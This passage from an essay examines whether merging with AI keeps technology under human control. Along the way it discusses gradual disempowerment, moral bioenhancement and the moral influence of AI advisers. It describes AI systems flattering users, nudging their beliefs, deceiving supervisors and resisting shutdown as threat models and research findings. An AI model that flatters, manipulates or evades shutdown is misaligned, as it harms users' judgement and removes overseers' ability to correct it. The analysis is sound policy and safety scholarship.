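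Differences in thinking speed could exclude the unenhanced too. If the government allowed six months for comments on a proposed law, an emulation running at ten times human speed would have the equivalent of five years to prepare its case. The unenhanced could hire emulations to argue for them, but would find it hard to check how good the work was.

The best protection the unenhanced have is their numbers. In a democracy where nine voters in ten are unenhanced, they can win any election in which they vote together. Whole brain emulation could end that advantage by allowing people to be copied. If the copies are persons, a threshold view gives each of them an equal claim to a vote, and whoever owned enough computers could create a majority. Lawmakers could refuse to let copies vote, but that would deny some persons equal rights because of how they came into existence, and the enhanced could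 later use that precedent against the unenhanced.

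## Whether merging would keep technology under human control

Emulations that outvoted everyone else would at least be copies of people. Many supporters of merging are more afraid that control will pass to machines that were not copied from people. They accept step 6 of the argument, that people may lose control of technology, but think merging with it is the best way to prevent this. If they are right, the technology that threatens unenhanced people could also protect humanity from AI, and refusing it would be reckless.

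### The case for merging

Altman described humans and AI as two species that will come into conflict if both want to be dominant and only one can be, so he wrote that "a merge is probably our best-case scenario". Otherwise, he suggested, humans might be only the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the operating system. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Merge We're Not Ready For* (2026) starts from Altman's essay and adds that people might also merge with one another, leaving far fewer separate minds.

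Elon Musk had a similar reason for founding Neuralink. Shen (2017) reported his tweet that the aspiration was to "avoid AI becoming other". In interviews for Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain’s Magical Future*, Musk said that AI might go rogue or that a small group might monopolise it. He wanted to spread the power widely, arguing that a world where everyone had Superman's powers would be fine but a world with only one Superman might not be. According to ITPro's *Elon Musk*, he told a conference in Dubai that a high-bandwidth link to the brain "maybe solves the control problem".

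Vitalik Buterin, who created the blockchain platform Ethereum and whom Wiblin interviewed about merging, would prefer ordinary software that keeps people involved. For example, he would rather an artist and an AI improve a picture together than have an image generator do everything after one instruction. If AI systems needed human judgement at every stage, people would have less reason to hand over high-level planning, and the systems would be less likely to carry out a plan nobody wanted. But Buterin doubts that people operating such tools by hand could keep up with an AI that thinks a thousand times faster. He therefore favours brain interfaces and perhaps eventually uploading, led by an open-source movement rather than private companies.

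Dean Ball, a writer on technology policy, compares merging to the invention of writing, which made long chains of reasoning possible. In Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap*, Ball predicts that everyone will command AI assistants equivalent to a company of ten people, then a hundred, then a thousand. Ball argues that augmenting the brain is probably the only way to keep up with what they produce, though wearable devices may be enough.

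In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) surveyed proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what a human mind can. They listed merging among the most promising for the medium term. They preferred uploading minds to computers over implants, because a biological brain would slow down any system it was part of. But they thought uploading would probably be only a temporary solution, since people would eventually build AI that outperformed uploads at everything.

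All these versions assume that interfaces will arrive before AI escapes human control, that the human part of the joint system will keep contributing something, and that the system will keep human aims.

The computer scientist Stuart Russell thinks merging addresses the problem too late. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he remarks that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they may have made a mistake. He would rather build AI that is uncertain about what people want and therefore defers to them. Redesigning a few AI systems seems easier than operating on billions of people, but it requires developers to cooperate. Musk turned to merging partly because he felt that nobody had listened to his years of warnings about AI.

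### Will interfaces arrive in time?

In his 2017 interviews, Musk predicted that people without disabilities would be able to use a brain interface in about 8 to 10 years, or between 2025 and 2027. He also predicted that AI would beat people at complex video games such as Dota 2, which it could not yet do. OpenAI's software beat the game's world champions in April 2019. By late 2026, AI agents were often completing software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, while Neuralink had only just received permission for a pivotal trial in patients.

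Testing is one reason for the difference. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, found in 2025 that the length of software tasks AI could complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, that length more than triples in 12 months, the period over which researchers in Neuralink's speech trial watch for harm. So by the end of an interface's safety trial, AI would be far more capable than the generation the interface was designed for. Software updates could improve the interface but couldn't add electrodes.

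Devices that don't need surgery may come sooner. In *Why I’m leaving OpenAI to build telepathy*, Bashkansky (2026) describes joining Conduit, which is training models to turn brain signals recorded outside the skull into text, and predicts that within a couple of years people will talk to AI mainly by thought. But even a perfect thought-reading headband would only let people give an AI instructions faster, and would not make the AI obey them.

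A faster connection would also leave most of the gap. Musk told the Dubai audience that computers can communicate at a trillion bits per second and people at about 10. On those figures, machines are 100 billion times faster. With the megabit-per-second link he later predicted, they would still be a million times faster.

Uploading could close more of the gap, but it would have to come before dangerous AI. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI and compared enhancing a brain to upgrading a living bird until it can carry passengers, which is much harder than designing a Boeing 747. They also suggest that uploading may be easier than building AI, just as someone who knows nothing about architecture may find it easier to copy a house than to design one. So far the aeroplane analogy has held up better, because AI already does a lot of skilled work, while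 nobody has fully emulated even a worm.

AI might speed up research on interfaces and emulation, but people would have to control a very capable AI during that research, without the protection merging was supposed to give them. Merging could still arrive in time if AI progress slowed greatly or the dangerous stage were decades away.

People have arguably already merged with machines through phones and chatbots. This kind of merging protects them much less than the kind Musk and Buterin have in mind, because the AI stays on a company's computers, with whatever aims its training gave it.

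### What the human part contributes

Vinge argued in 1993 that amplifying people should be easier than building AI, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in making a mind. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. In 2005 two amateurs with three computers won such a tournament against a field that included grandmasters with computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds very little. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may consult programs, nearly every game is now a draw.

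Other tasks show a similar pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. Working together improved on people's results by 0.46 when they were better than the AI, but adding a person made the AI's results worse by 0.54 when the AI was better.

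Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with experiments that used the same method for different tasks. People identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. For spotting fake hotel reviews, the figures were 55%, 73% and 69%. The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to trust it. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

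If this pattern continues, human judgement will help with fewer tasks as AI improves. But the experiments are now mainly of historical interest, because the AI in them was much weaker than today's. Most of them also asked people to choose from a fixed set of options. In tasks where people created something, such as writing, working with AI gave an average gain of 0.19, though the true effect could have been zero. Only three experiments divided the work in advance so that the person and the AI each did what they were best at.

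Newer evidence from medicine is more encouraging. *Human-AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, published in 2025, combined 40,762 diagnoses by doctors with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups diagnosed more accurately than single doctors, groups of doctors, single models and groups of models. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* attributes this to doctors and models making different mistakes, which cancelled out.

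Because of this effect, even a much weaker partner can help. Suppose two AIs and a doctor vote on a yes-or-no question and make their mistakes independently. If each AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 60%, the majority is right 91.8% of the time. If each AI is right 99% of the time, the majority is right 99.2% of the time, so the gain over a single AI shrinks from 1.8 percentage points to 0.2.

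Merging could remove even this benefit. The doctors in the study helped because they reached their own conclusions before a program combined the answers. An implant that fed the AI's suggestions into a doctor's thinking would make the two more likely to share mistakes. A separate person who can disagree may be better at catching errors than one closely connected to the AI.

Hugo de Garis, an AI researcher whom Sotala and Yampolskiy discuss, argued that a computer might have so much more processing power than a brain that combining the two would produce something hardly different from a pure AI. Kurzweil once similarly said that connecting brains to computers would let people keep pace for only a couple of extra decades. Sotala and Yampolskiy reply that the result depends on the method of merging, since an extension built on the same principles as the brain might leave someone recognisably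 human.

Besides skill, the human part of a merged mind could supply its aims. A business owner doesn't have to be better at accounting than the accountant, as long as the owner decides what the business is for. By 2026 many programmers worked roughly this way, giving an AI agent a few sentences of instructions for a task it could spend hours on.

Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, offers a simple model of why this is harder than it sounds. Let H be the brain's processing capacity and F the flow of information between the brain and the machine. The capacity for genuine consent is a function g that rises with both. But the brain can't handle a flow greater than its own capacity, so F is at most H, and

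capacity for consent = g(H, F) ≤ g(H, H).

This limit does not depend on the machine's power. Someone who can properly consider 100 decisions a day can check one in ten if the machine part makes 1,000, but only one in 10,000 if it makes a million. Kitamura proposes adding lab-grown brain tissue, which would raise H but might also change who the person is.

The result follows from Kitamura's assumption that the brain itself must do whatever thinking makes consent valid. In practice, people consent to a lot that they never check, as when a patient agrees to an operation without approving each cut. But this is safe only because the surgeon also wants the patient to get well. Similarly, a merged person could safely leave most decisions to the machine part only if that part already had the right aims, and giving AI the right aims is the problem that merging was supposed to avoid.

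### Who would steer a merged mind

The conflict Altman fears would come from incompatible goals between humans and AI, and merging does not automatically change those goals. If the goals are already compatible, there is no conflict to prevent, and if they aren't, a link to the brain gives the AI a new way to influence people. Buterin's version handles this best because it would connect people to tools that leave the planning to the user, though someone else may be able to influence those tools.

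The maker of an implant would have the easiest access. *AI as IA* warns that a company could program an AI adviser to nudge users towards choices that benefit the company or its partners. Even text on a screen can change minds this way. In a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues, about 1,500 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society. Those who used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side were more likely to argue for that side, and to agree with it in a survey afterwards. A suggestion from an implant might be harder to resist, because it could feel like the user's own idea.

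Small nudges can have large effects. If a popular device caused 2% of voters to switch from one candidate to the other, the margin between them would change by four percentage points. Musk himself warned in Axios' *Elon Musk* that AI could produce "incredibly effective propaganda" and influence elections. A device that could write to the brain would give propagandists a far better tool than a news feed.

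Intruders could do the same without the maker's knowledge. Wait But Why imagines hackers changing people's thoughts or votes without those people finding out. Medical implants already have security flaws. In 2017, American regulators announced a recall of about 465,000 pacemakers for a software update, because a hacker within radio range could have changed their settings. Uploads would be even more exposed. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an attacker who seized the computer running an upload could replace the upload with a copy of a mind loyal to the attacker.

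The software might also steer its user without anybody intending it. Bashkansky imagines a morning in 2027 when a headband sends the wearer's thoughts to a coding agent every ten seconds. While making coffee, the wearer briefly thinks about the next day's lunch with a job candidate. The agent decides an updated chart would be useful for the conversation and assigns another agent to make one. Bashkansky presents this as attractive, and the chart is harmless, but the wearer never asked for it. People have many passing thoughts they would never act on. *AI as IA* raises the question of whether someone would be fully responsible for a harmful command that began as an automatic thought.

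Software that learned to please its user could be worse. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that a machine built to satisfy people's preferences might change their brains so that they wanted whatever was easiest to provide. An implant that stimulated the brain could do this directly, while a chatbot could do it only by persuasion.

Doctors have already seen electrical brain stimulation change what patients want. In a case reported in 2014, a Dutch man developed a passion for Johnny Cash's music after receiving a deep brain stimulator for obsessive-compulsive disorder. When the battery ran down, he went back to his old favourites. Another Dutch patient's stimulator relieved his severe Parkinson's disease but made him manic. With it switched off, he was of sound mind but could barely move. His doctors asked him to decide while it was off, and he chose to live with it on, in a psychiatric hospital.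 He could decide clearly because the device could be switched off and his doctors understood what it was doing. A merged person who needed the machine part in order to think might not be able to switch it off and still make such a decision.

Publishing the code, as Buterin wants, would help outsiders catch a dishonest maker. It would help less with an AI model, whose behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that even its developers only partly understand.

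### Value drift

Value drift is a gradual change in what people care about, away from what they would earlier have endorsed, and it can happen without anyone steering them. It can be good, and many people are glad to have lost the prejudices they grew up with. But it is a problem for control because each step can look harmless to the person who approves it. Suppose each update to a merged mind replaces a random 1% of its priorities. After 100 updates, about 37% of the original priorities would remain, even if the person compared each version with the previous one and saw almost no difference.

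Altman's essay gives an example of drift that has already started. It says that phones tell people what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that Altman found it very hard to resist the algorithms. Altman offers this as evidence that the merge has begun. It is also evidence against the claim that merging keeps people in control, because the companies and their software gained influence over users, who gained little influence over them.

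Closer forms of merging could change people more. The engineer Kevin Warwick, whom Sotala and Yampolskiy cite, suggested that people joined to machines might develop "cyborg values" different from ordinary human ones. Competition could also change values by favouring minds that give up whatever slows them down. A society of merged minds might then stay firmly in control of its technology but care about very little that people care about now.

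The philosopher Susan Schneider doubts that the original person would survive merging with a machine. In *Artificial You* (2019), she imagines someone who gradually replaces parts of the brain with microchips. Nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, so the person might slowly cease to experience anything. Even if the result was conscious, so many changes might have replaced the original person with a new one. Schneider concludes that people should be very cautious about replacing their brains when they can't answer these questions.

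This is a strong objection to complete replacement, but it hardly applies to a speech decoder that leaves nearly all of the brain unchanged. It also matters less for humanity's safety than for the people choosing to merge, most of whom presumably hope to survive the process. As Sotala and Yampolskiy observe, uploads that defended people against dangerous AI would be useful even if they were unconscious or weren't the same individuals as the originals.

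### Losing control to a machine, an elite or competition

Whether merging helps also depends on how people would lose control.

| How people lose control | Who decides what happens | Can people reverse it? | Effect of merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine has other aims | The machine | Probably not, once it can stop them from switching it off | Could help people supervise it, if ready in time, but could also give it access to their brains |
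| A small enhanced group takes over | The group's members | Sometimes, while the group is divided or needs other people | Harmful if only the group has it; may help if everyone does |
| Competition pushes people aside | Nobody decides the overall result | Early on, through common rules; later it becomes much harder | Helps only while the human part makes the system more competitive |

Merging is most appealing as a defence against a machine whose aims differ from ours. People who could think faster might notice deception sooner, and early uploads might help to control newer AI for a while. Sotala and Yampolskiy suggest uploading a research team and running it faster than everyone else. At a hundred times normal speed, the team would have a century to work on AI safety in one year, and might not have to cut corners to beat competitors.

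Under the same plan, merging could hand control to a small group, because a team with a century's head start could probably take over if it wanted to. Sotala and Yampolskiy say the team would need to be extremely trustworthy. Giving everyone the technology, as Musk wants, would avoid such an elite. But emulation is the form of merging most likely to give its first owner a sudden lead, which would make equal access both most important and hardest to arrange.

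People can sometimes recover from rule by a small group, since dictators die and their allies betray them. Spain, for example, became a democracy within a few years of Franco's death in 1975. Enhancement could make such recoveries rarer by greatly extending rulers' lives and giving them machines to do the work of soldiers and officials.

Competition is the hardest case for defenders of merging, because people can lose control of technology without there being an enemy to outthink. In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner asked why people so often feel that technology is out of control when human beings make all the decisions about it. Part of his answer was "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their goals to suit the means they have. A school that wants to improve its teaching might buy software that measures test scores, and end up defining good teaching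 as whatever raises them. Nobody takes control away from the teachers, but the school no longer pursues its original goal.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to AI. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need people. They depend on workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have to keep them reasonably healthy and content. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, that need disappears and people's ability to steer these systems weakens. A state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less need to listen to its citizens, much as some oil-rich governments can ignore theirs.

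According to Kulveit and colleagues, companies that insist on human oversight would lose business to those that don't. Those competitors could then use their profits to push laws and public opinion towards further automation. People might also stop learning skills that they expected AI to take over, which would make them easier to replace. They might stay rich while the economy serves human purposes less and less. At worst, the competition for land and energy that Korinek and Stiglitz described would leave them unable to afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues consider this loss of human influence effectively irreversible and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop it.

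Merging offers some hope here, because people who could do valuable work would still be needed. But it doesn't remove the pressure to cut them out. Suppose a merged worker's machine part takes m seconds to propose a decision and the human part takes h seconds to approve it. Without the approval, the system would be faster by a factor of

(h + m) ÷ m.

If the human approval takes 9 units of time (h) and the machine's work takes 1 (m), dropping the approval makes the system 10 times as fast. If better AI reduces m to 0.1, dropping it makes the system 91 times as fast. Better AI therefore makes it more tempting to remove the approval, even when it happens inside the worker's own head. People might set their implants to approve decisions automatically, as many now accept terms and conditions without reading them.

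*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises similar scenarios by Kulveit and colleagues and by Atoosa Kasirzadeh for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people steadily lose power. This assumption is doubtful, because people who lose their jobs still have votes, at least at first, and could demand limits on AI. Competition also doesn't always push people out of jobs. Airliners can fly themselves for most of a journey, but regulators require two pilots on nearly all of them. No airline loses business by obeying, because its rivals have to obey too.

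Such rules are much easier to make early. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as an unintentional, non-linear process in which small disruptions weaken society until a single event causes a catastrophe. If that is right, slow and comfortable change in the early years is weak evidence of how much time is left.

Ball supports merging but concedes much of this worry. He thinks every individual should be free to decide whether to merge, but expects people who do to outcompete those who don't, "perhaps comically so". He therefore expects that governments will have to protect people who opt out, and doubts that market forces alone can do so. If he is right that people will need the state's help to refuse merging, then merging will not have given them control over this part of their future.

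### Is an enhanced person like a misaligned AI?

An AI is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers or users don't want. A radically enhanced person could be dangerous in some of the same ways. Both would be more capable than the people trying to supervise them and could hide their intentions. Money and influence would help either of them achieve almost any goal, so even a harmless aim might lead them to acquire power. Anyone who would trust an enhanced person but not an equally capable AI needs to explain why.

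The best reason to think merging would keep technology under human control is that an enhanced person starts with human motives. Most people love their families, feel guilt and dislike watching others suffer. Developers have to train something similar into an AI and can't yet be sure they have succeeded. Other people also have a lifetime's experience of judging human character. And an enhanced person would usually have friends, a reputation and a country whose laws they had always obeyed.

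But human motives include ambition. People descend from ancestors who competed for status and mates, and some people have killed millions to gain or keep power. For this reason, Vinge thought a mind built from scratch might be gentler, though an AI trained on human writing could also pick up ambition. The first people to get a powerful enhancement might be unusually ambitious, because ambitious people would try hardest to get it.

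Screening could exclude some dangerous people but would miss others. About one person in a hundred is a psychopath, by common estimates, so 10,000 randomly chosen enhanced people would include about 100. Sotala and Yampolskiy cite research suggesting that therapy may make psychopaths more dangerous by improving their social skills, though they note that other researchers are more optimistic. Cognitive enhancement could have the same effect. Most people have also never had the chance to seize a country, so their good behaviour in ordinary life is limited evidence of how they would behave with far more power.

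An enhanced person may be harder to correct than an AI. Developers can run thousands of copies of an AI in simulated situations to see how it behaves, examine its internal workings, and restore an earlier version if something goes wrong. These methods are imperfect, but nobody could lawfully use them on a person without consent. Someone whose values had drifted might refuse to be restored to an earlier version, and would have a much stronger right to refuse than software does.

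## Ways to keep moral and social development in step

An enhanced person with dangerous values would be hard to correct, so most proposals involve acting before enhancement. Some would improve people's motives with drugs or brain stimulation, or their judgement with teaching and advice. Others would instead control which enhancements become available, in what order and to whom.

### Drugs and brain stimulation

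Moral bioenhancement is the most direct response to the mismatch between human power and motives. Persson and Savulescu mainly want to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, which they think have a biological basis that medicine could alter. *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* (Kudlek, 2022) describes other targets, including empathy, aggression and self-control.

Oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding, became the favourite candidate in 2005. Michael Kosfeld and colleagues had men play a trust game, in which one player can send money to a stranger, the experimenters triple it, and the stranger decides how much to return. A nasal spray of oxytocin raised the average amount sent by 17%, though only 58 men played the sender. Kosfeld's paper became the most cited ever published on the hormone, according to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* (Leng,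 Leng and Ludwig, 2022).

The finding did not hold up well. Leng and colleagues cite a 2015 review that counted six failures to replicate it. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce another result, that oxytocin made people more willing to hand over private information in an open envelope. *Oxytocin and Trust* describes a much larger test, which gave 677 men in Germany and Belgium either the spray or a placebo and found no general effect on trust. Ernst Fehr, senior author on the 2005 paper, was part of the team that ran this test.

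Oxytocin may still increase trust in unusually distrustful men. The data from that test contained hints of this effect. Vogt, Bengart and colleagues then tested 359 such men in a preregistered study using an anonymous game, *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*, and found that oxytocin raised trust by about 15%.

But trusting strangers more does not necessarily make people better, and it makes them easier to cheat. *The Role of Oxytocin in Antisocial Personality Disorders* describes a trial in which 60 men could lie about their results to benefit their group. Those who had taken oxytocin lied more. In another trial, with 259 people, oxytocin made self-interested players more cooperative towards partners they had met and more selfish towards anonymous ones. A drug like this could strengthen the group loyalty that Persson and Savulescu want to counteract.

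The evidence on serotonin is a little more promising. The most common antidepressants leave more serotonin active between neurons. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues asked 89 healthy people how much money they would give up to prevent painful electric shocks. After a placebo, people paid about 35 pence a shock to protect themselves and 44 pence to protect a stranger. After one dose of the antidepressant citalopram, they paid 60 and 73 pence. The drug made people more averse to harm in general but didn't make them care more about the stranger relative to themselves. Tens of millions of people already take such drugs, with no obvious moral transformation.

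Hu, Moisa and Ruff (2026), in *Augmentation of frontoparietal gamma-band phase coupling enhances human altruistic behavior*, used weak electric currents instead. They had previously found that people were more altruistic if activity in a frontal and a parietal brain area rose and fell in step at a high frequency. They therefore applied synchronised currents to both areas while 44 people repeatedly chose between two ways of dividing money with an anonymous partner. Participants picked the more generous option 16% of the time during this stimulation and 15% during a sham version. The difference passed a one-tailed test, which looks only for a change in the predicted direction, but its 95% confidence interval just included zero. The experiment also measured choices only during the stimulation session, so it can't show whether any extra generosity lasts.

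Persson and Savulescu's argument needs far more than this. If a thousand times as many people had a dangerous ability, their average willingness to use it would have to fall to a thousandth of its former level to keep the risk the same. The best trials so far have changed how people handle small sums of money. *The ethical desirability of moral bioenhancement* (Specker, Focquaert and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 85 articles and concluded that many authors overestimated what was feasible and few discussed safety. It recommended studying treatments for people with specific moral disorders instead of plans to improve all of humanity.

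Persson and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, concede that biomedical methods are one tool among several, perhaps not the most important, and that none exists for many of the biases that worry them, such as caring more about the near future than the distant one. They still want research into such methods because they doubt that teaching alone can overcome those biases. That is a reasonable case for funding the research, but it gives no reason to expect a working method before radical enhancement arrives.

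### Freedom and the meaning of "better"

Harris objects that a person who cannot do wrong deserves no credit for doing right: "Without the freedom to fall, good cannot be a choice." *The epidemiology of moral bioenhancement* (Gibson, 2020) describes the dispute that followed. Persson and Savulescu reply that biology already restricts what people can bring themselves to do, for instance by making them averse to hurting others, and that some of these restrictions are good. The philosopher Vojin Rakić answers that free will has a threshold, and that compulsory moral enhancement would push people below it. He considers saving humanity this way to be a kind of Ultimate Harm itself.

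A drug that made cruelty more repulsive would give people a motive that kind people already have, and few people think kind people are less free because they couldn't torture a child. Harris's objection has more force against a device that blocks an act no matter what the person wants. In 2012 Savulescu and Persson imagined such a device, a "God Machine" that monitors everyone's thoughts and changes a person's mind only when they are about to do something gravely wrong, such as murder. People who never formed such an intention would never notice it. But somebody would have to build the machine and decide what counts as gravely wrong, and whoever controlled it could use it to rule everyone else.

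A gentler enhancer would preserve people's freedom, but it would not stop a determined attacker. The methods most likely to prevent a catastrophe are therefore the ones that threaten freedom most.

People also disagree about what counts as morally better. In a small 2010 trial, citalopram made volunteers less willing to approve of killing one person to save several. That is an improvement to someone who thinks killing is always wrong, but an unwanted side effect to someone who wants to save as many lives as possible. More altruism isn't always better either. Kudlek notes that suicide bombers can be altruistic in giving their lives for a cause. Some supporters therefore want to improve people's judgment of when empathy is appropriate, rather than just increase empathy, but no drug is known to improve that judgment.

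Robert Sparrow worries that a public programme of moral enhancement would threaten equality. It would have to identify some citizens as morally better than others, which conflicts with the idea that all citizens are equals, and the morally enhanced might gain more than their share of political power. A programme could avoid most of the disagreement by aiming only to reduce the desire to kill large numbers of people, which almost everyone condemns, but it would still need a treatment that worked on the few people who have that desire.

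### Volunteers and compulsion

Those people are also the least likely to volunteer. In the earlier model of catastrophic risk, a million people have a dangerous ability and the yearly risk is 63%. If a random 90% of them took a perfect moral enhancer, the risk would fall to about 10%. If the 10% who refused included everyone who was actually dangerous, the risk would stay at 63%.

For this reason, Persson and Savulescu wrote in 2008 that safe moral enhancement should be obligatory, like education or fluoride in the water. Gibson notes that they have since moved away from this position. In 2019 the philosopher Parker Crutchfield went further, arguing that a compulsory programme should also be secret. A government that could secretly change its citizens' morals would be at least as frightening as the danger it was trying to prevent, and nobody could check whether it had made them kinder or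 merely more obedient.

Gibson looks for a way to protect everyone without compulsion. Bad behaviour can spread from person to person, rather like a disease, so if enough people were "immune", the others would encounter it less often. By the standard formula for vaccines, the share of people who need the treatment is

(1 − 1 ÷ R) ÷ E,

where R is the number of people each case would otherwise infect and E is the fraction of treated people whom the treatment protects. If R is 3, a perfect treatment has to reach 67% of people and one that works on 80% has to reach 83%. One that works on half would not be enough even if everyone took it.

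This might work for corruption or mob violence, which people copy from each other, but it is less useful against a lone attacker. Measles can die out because a few isolated cases do little harm to a whole population, but one person who wants to release a plague might be able to harm all of it. Some attackers get their ideas from others, so fewer people might plan such attacks, but this wouldn't prevent all of them.

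### Teaching and institutions

Ordinary moral education has better evidence than any drug. *Information ethics education and artificial intelligence ethical judgment among university students* reports a trial that randomly assigned groups of students to a four-week ethics module or their usual coursework. Afterwards, the module group's average score for ethical judgement about AI was 0.75 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the median to about the 77th percentile. Frequent users of AI improved most, and part of the overall gain remained four weeks later.

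The weak point of ethics teaching is that people often don't act on their moral judgements. Persson and Savulescu observe that rich democracies officially value all human beings equally, yet only a few meet the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in aid. European Union law recognises animals as sentient, but farmers in the EU raise and kill billions of them for food. Students who learn to write better answers about ethics may likewise go on behaving as before.

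Institutions can reduce danger without improving anyone's character. The American armed forces, for example, don't let anyone handle a nuclear weapon alone. If one insider in 10,000 would misuse a weapon in a given year, and two randomly chosen insiders have to act together, the chance that both are willing is one in 100 million. No moral enhancer is likely to achieve that ten-thousandfold reduction. Laboratories could apply the same rule to dangerous viruses.

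But the calculation assumes that the two people are independent, which members of a cult are not. The rule also works only where an organisation controls access. If enhancement or AI allowed someone to make a weapon in a garage, they wouldn't need anyone else's agreement. Institutions would have to control the materials instead, for instance by requiring companies that make DNA to check every order.

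### Advice from AI

Conversation with AI changes people's morals fairly easily, whereas drugs have had limited success. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) had 124 people judge 20 moral dilemmas alone and, a week later, discuss the same dilemmas with a chatbot. One version of the chatbot argued from moral rules and the other from overall consequences. People moved towards the theory their chatbot argued for, leaving the two groups 0.9 to 1 standard deviations apart on the measures of each way of thinking. Two weeks later, without further contact with the chatbot, they were still 0.5 to 0.7 standard deviations apart.

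A second experiment, with 274 Americans, found that the change could affect political views. The chatbot never mentioned policy, but people who became more attached to moral rules after talking to it were less willing to vote for any of 11 proposed laws, on subjects from abortion to compulsory organ donation. The chatbot that argued from consequences had no such effect. The follow-up in the first experiment reused the dilemmas from the conversations, so some participants may have remembered arguments about particular cases without changing their general outlook. Memory is a less likely explanation for the effect on policy views.

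In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), fifty-three people in Hong Kong rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discussed some of them with a chatbot. If someone had been lenient, the chatbot argued for a stricter view, and the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4. If someone had been strict, it argued for leniency, and in the main comparison the average fell from 7.5 to 7.1. The changes lasted two weeks. Extreme ratings tend to be less extreme the second time, so some of this movement towards the middle of the scale could have been chance, but the researchers report ruling this out. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that talked about something else, so they apparently didn't notice its influence.

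These experiments show that AI can change people's moral views, but a change isn't necessarily an improvement. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, a 2025 experiment, found that advice influenced people's judgements about sacrificing one life to save five whether or not it came with a reason. The advice can also be arbitrary. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's verdict. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that verdicts also depend on how someone tells the story and asks for a judgement. A person who phrased a question differently might therefore come away with the opposite moral belief.

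Commercial advisers also flatter their users, which is a more systematic fault. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 posts from an online forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

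In three experiments with 2,405 people, flattering advice made participants 25% to 62% more sure that they were right in a quarrel, and 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends, compared with advice that didn't flatter. The smallest effects came from live conversations about participants' own quarrels, the most realistic setting. Telling people the advice came from an AI did not weaken its influence. Participants also trusted the flattering adviser more and wanted to use it again, so a company that trains its model to please customers has a reason to keep this fault.

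Better AI design can help. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) placed an AI teammate in group discussions of moral questions and scored how well people backed up their claims. Groups with a supportive AI scored 0.86, and groups without an AI scored 0.76. A contrarian AI made no difference. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. False beliefs about other groups contribute to a lot of prejudice, so an AI that patiently corrected them could help reduce it.

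Gordon and Ragonese mention "Socratic AI", which would question people about their reasons instead of giving them a verdict. This is more promising than an adviser with a fixed moral theory, because it leaves the conclusion to the user. But the developer would still decide which questions it asked. Many of the models in these studies are out of date, so their exact rates of flattery and inconsistency may no longer apply. Newer models could well give better advice, but they could also be more persuasive when their advice is bad. If hundreds of millions of people consult the same few models, a small bias in one of them could change a society's values faster than generations replace each other.

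### Stopping at moderate enhancement

Agar would allow moderate enhancements but not radical ones. He argues that radical enhancement risks creating post-persons and would also be bad for the people who chose it. Brennan (2023) summarises the reasons in *Weak transhumanism*. Radically enhanced people might find their earlier lives so dull that they stopped caring about them and lost touch with who they had been. Unenhanced scientists might have to accept discoveries they couldn't understand. People also enjoy sport partly because they can imagine what the players are doing, and superhuman feats would be harder to relate to.

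Agar argues that people should decide about radical enhancement by the values they have now, even though they might come to value other things afterwards and be glad they had changed. His argument gives someone a good reason to refuse enhancement, but a weaker reason to forbid it to others, who may already value unlimited curiosity more than their memories of school.

Brennan accepts Agar's worries but denies that they require a permanent limit on enhancement. A society could make one moderate improvement, wait until everyone was used to it, and then make another. If each generation were 20% more able than the last, people would be about six times as able after ten generations, although no parents would have found their children incomprehensible. Brennan adds three conditions to protect people's identity. A new enhancement should be moderate compared with the person's own starting point,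 that starting point should be measured at age two or later, and some enhancements should come before birth or in early childhood, when a person has few memories or settled values to lose.

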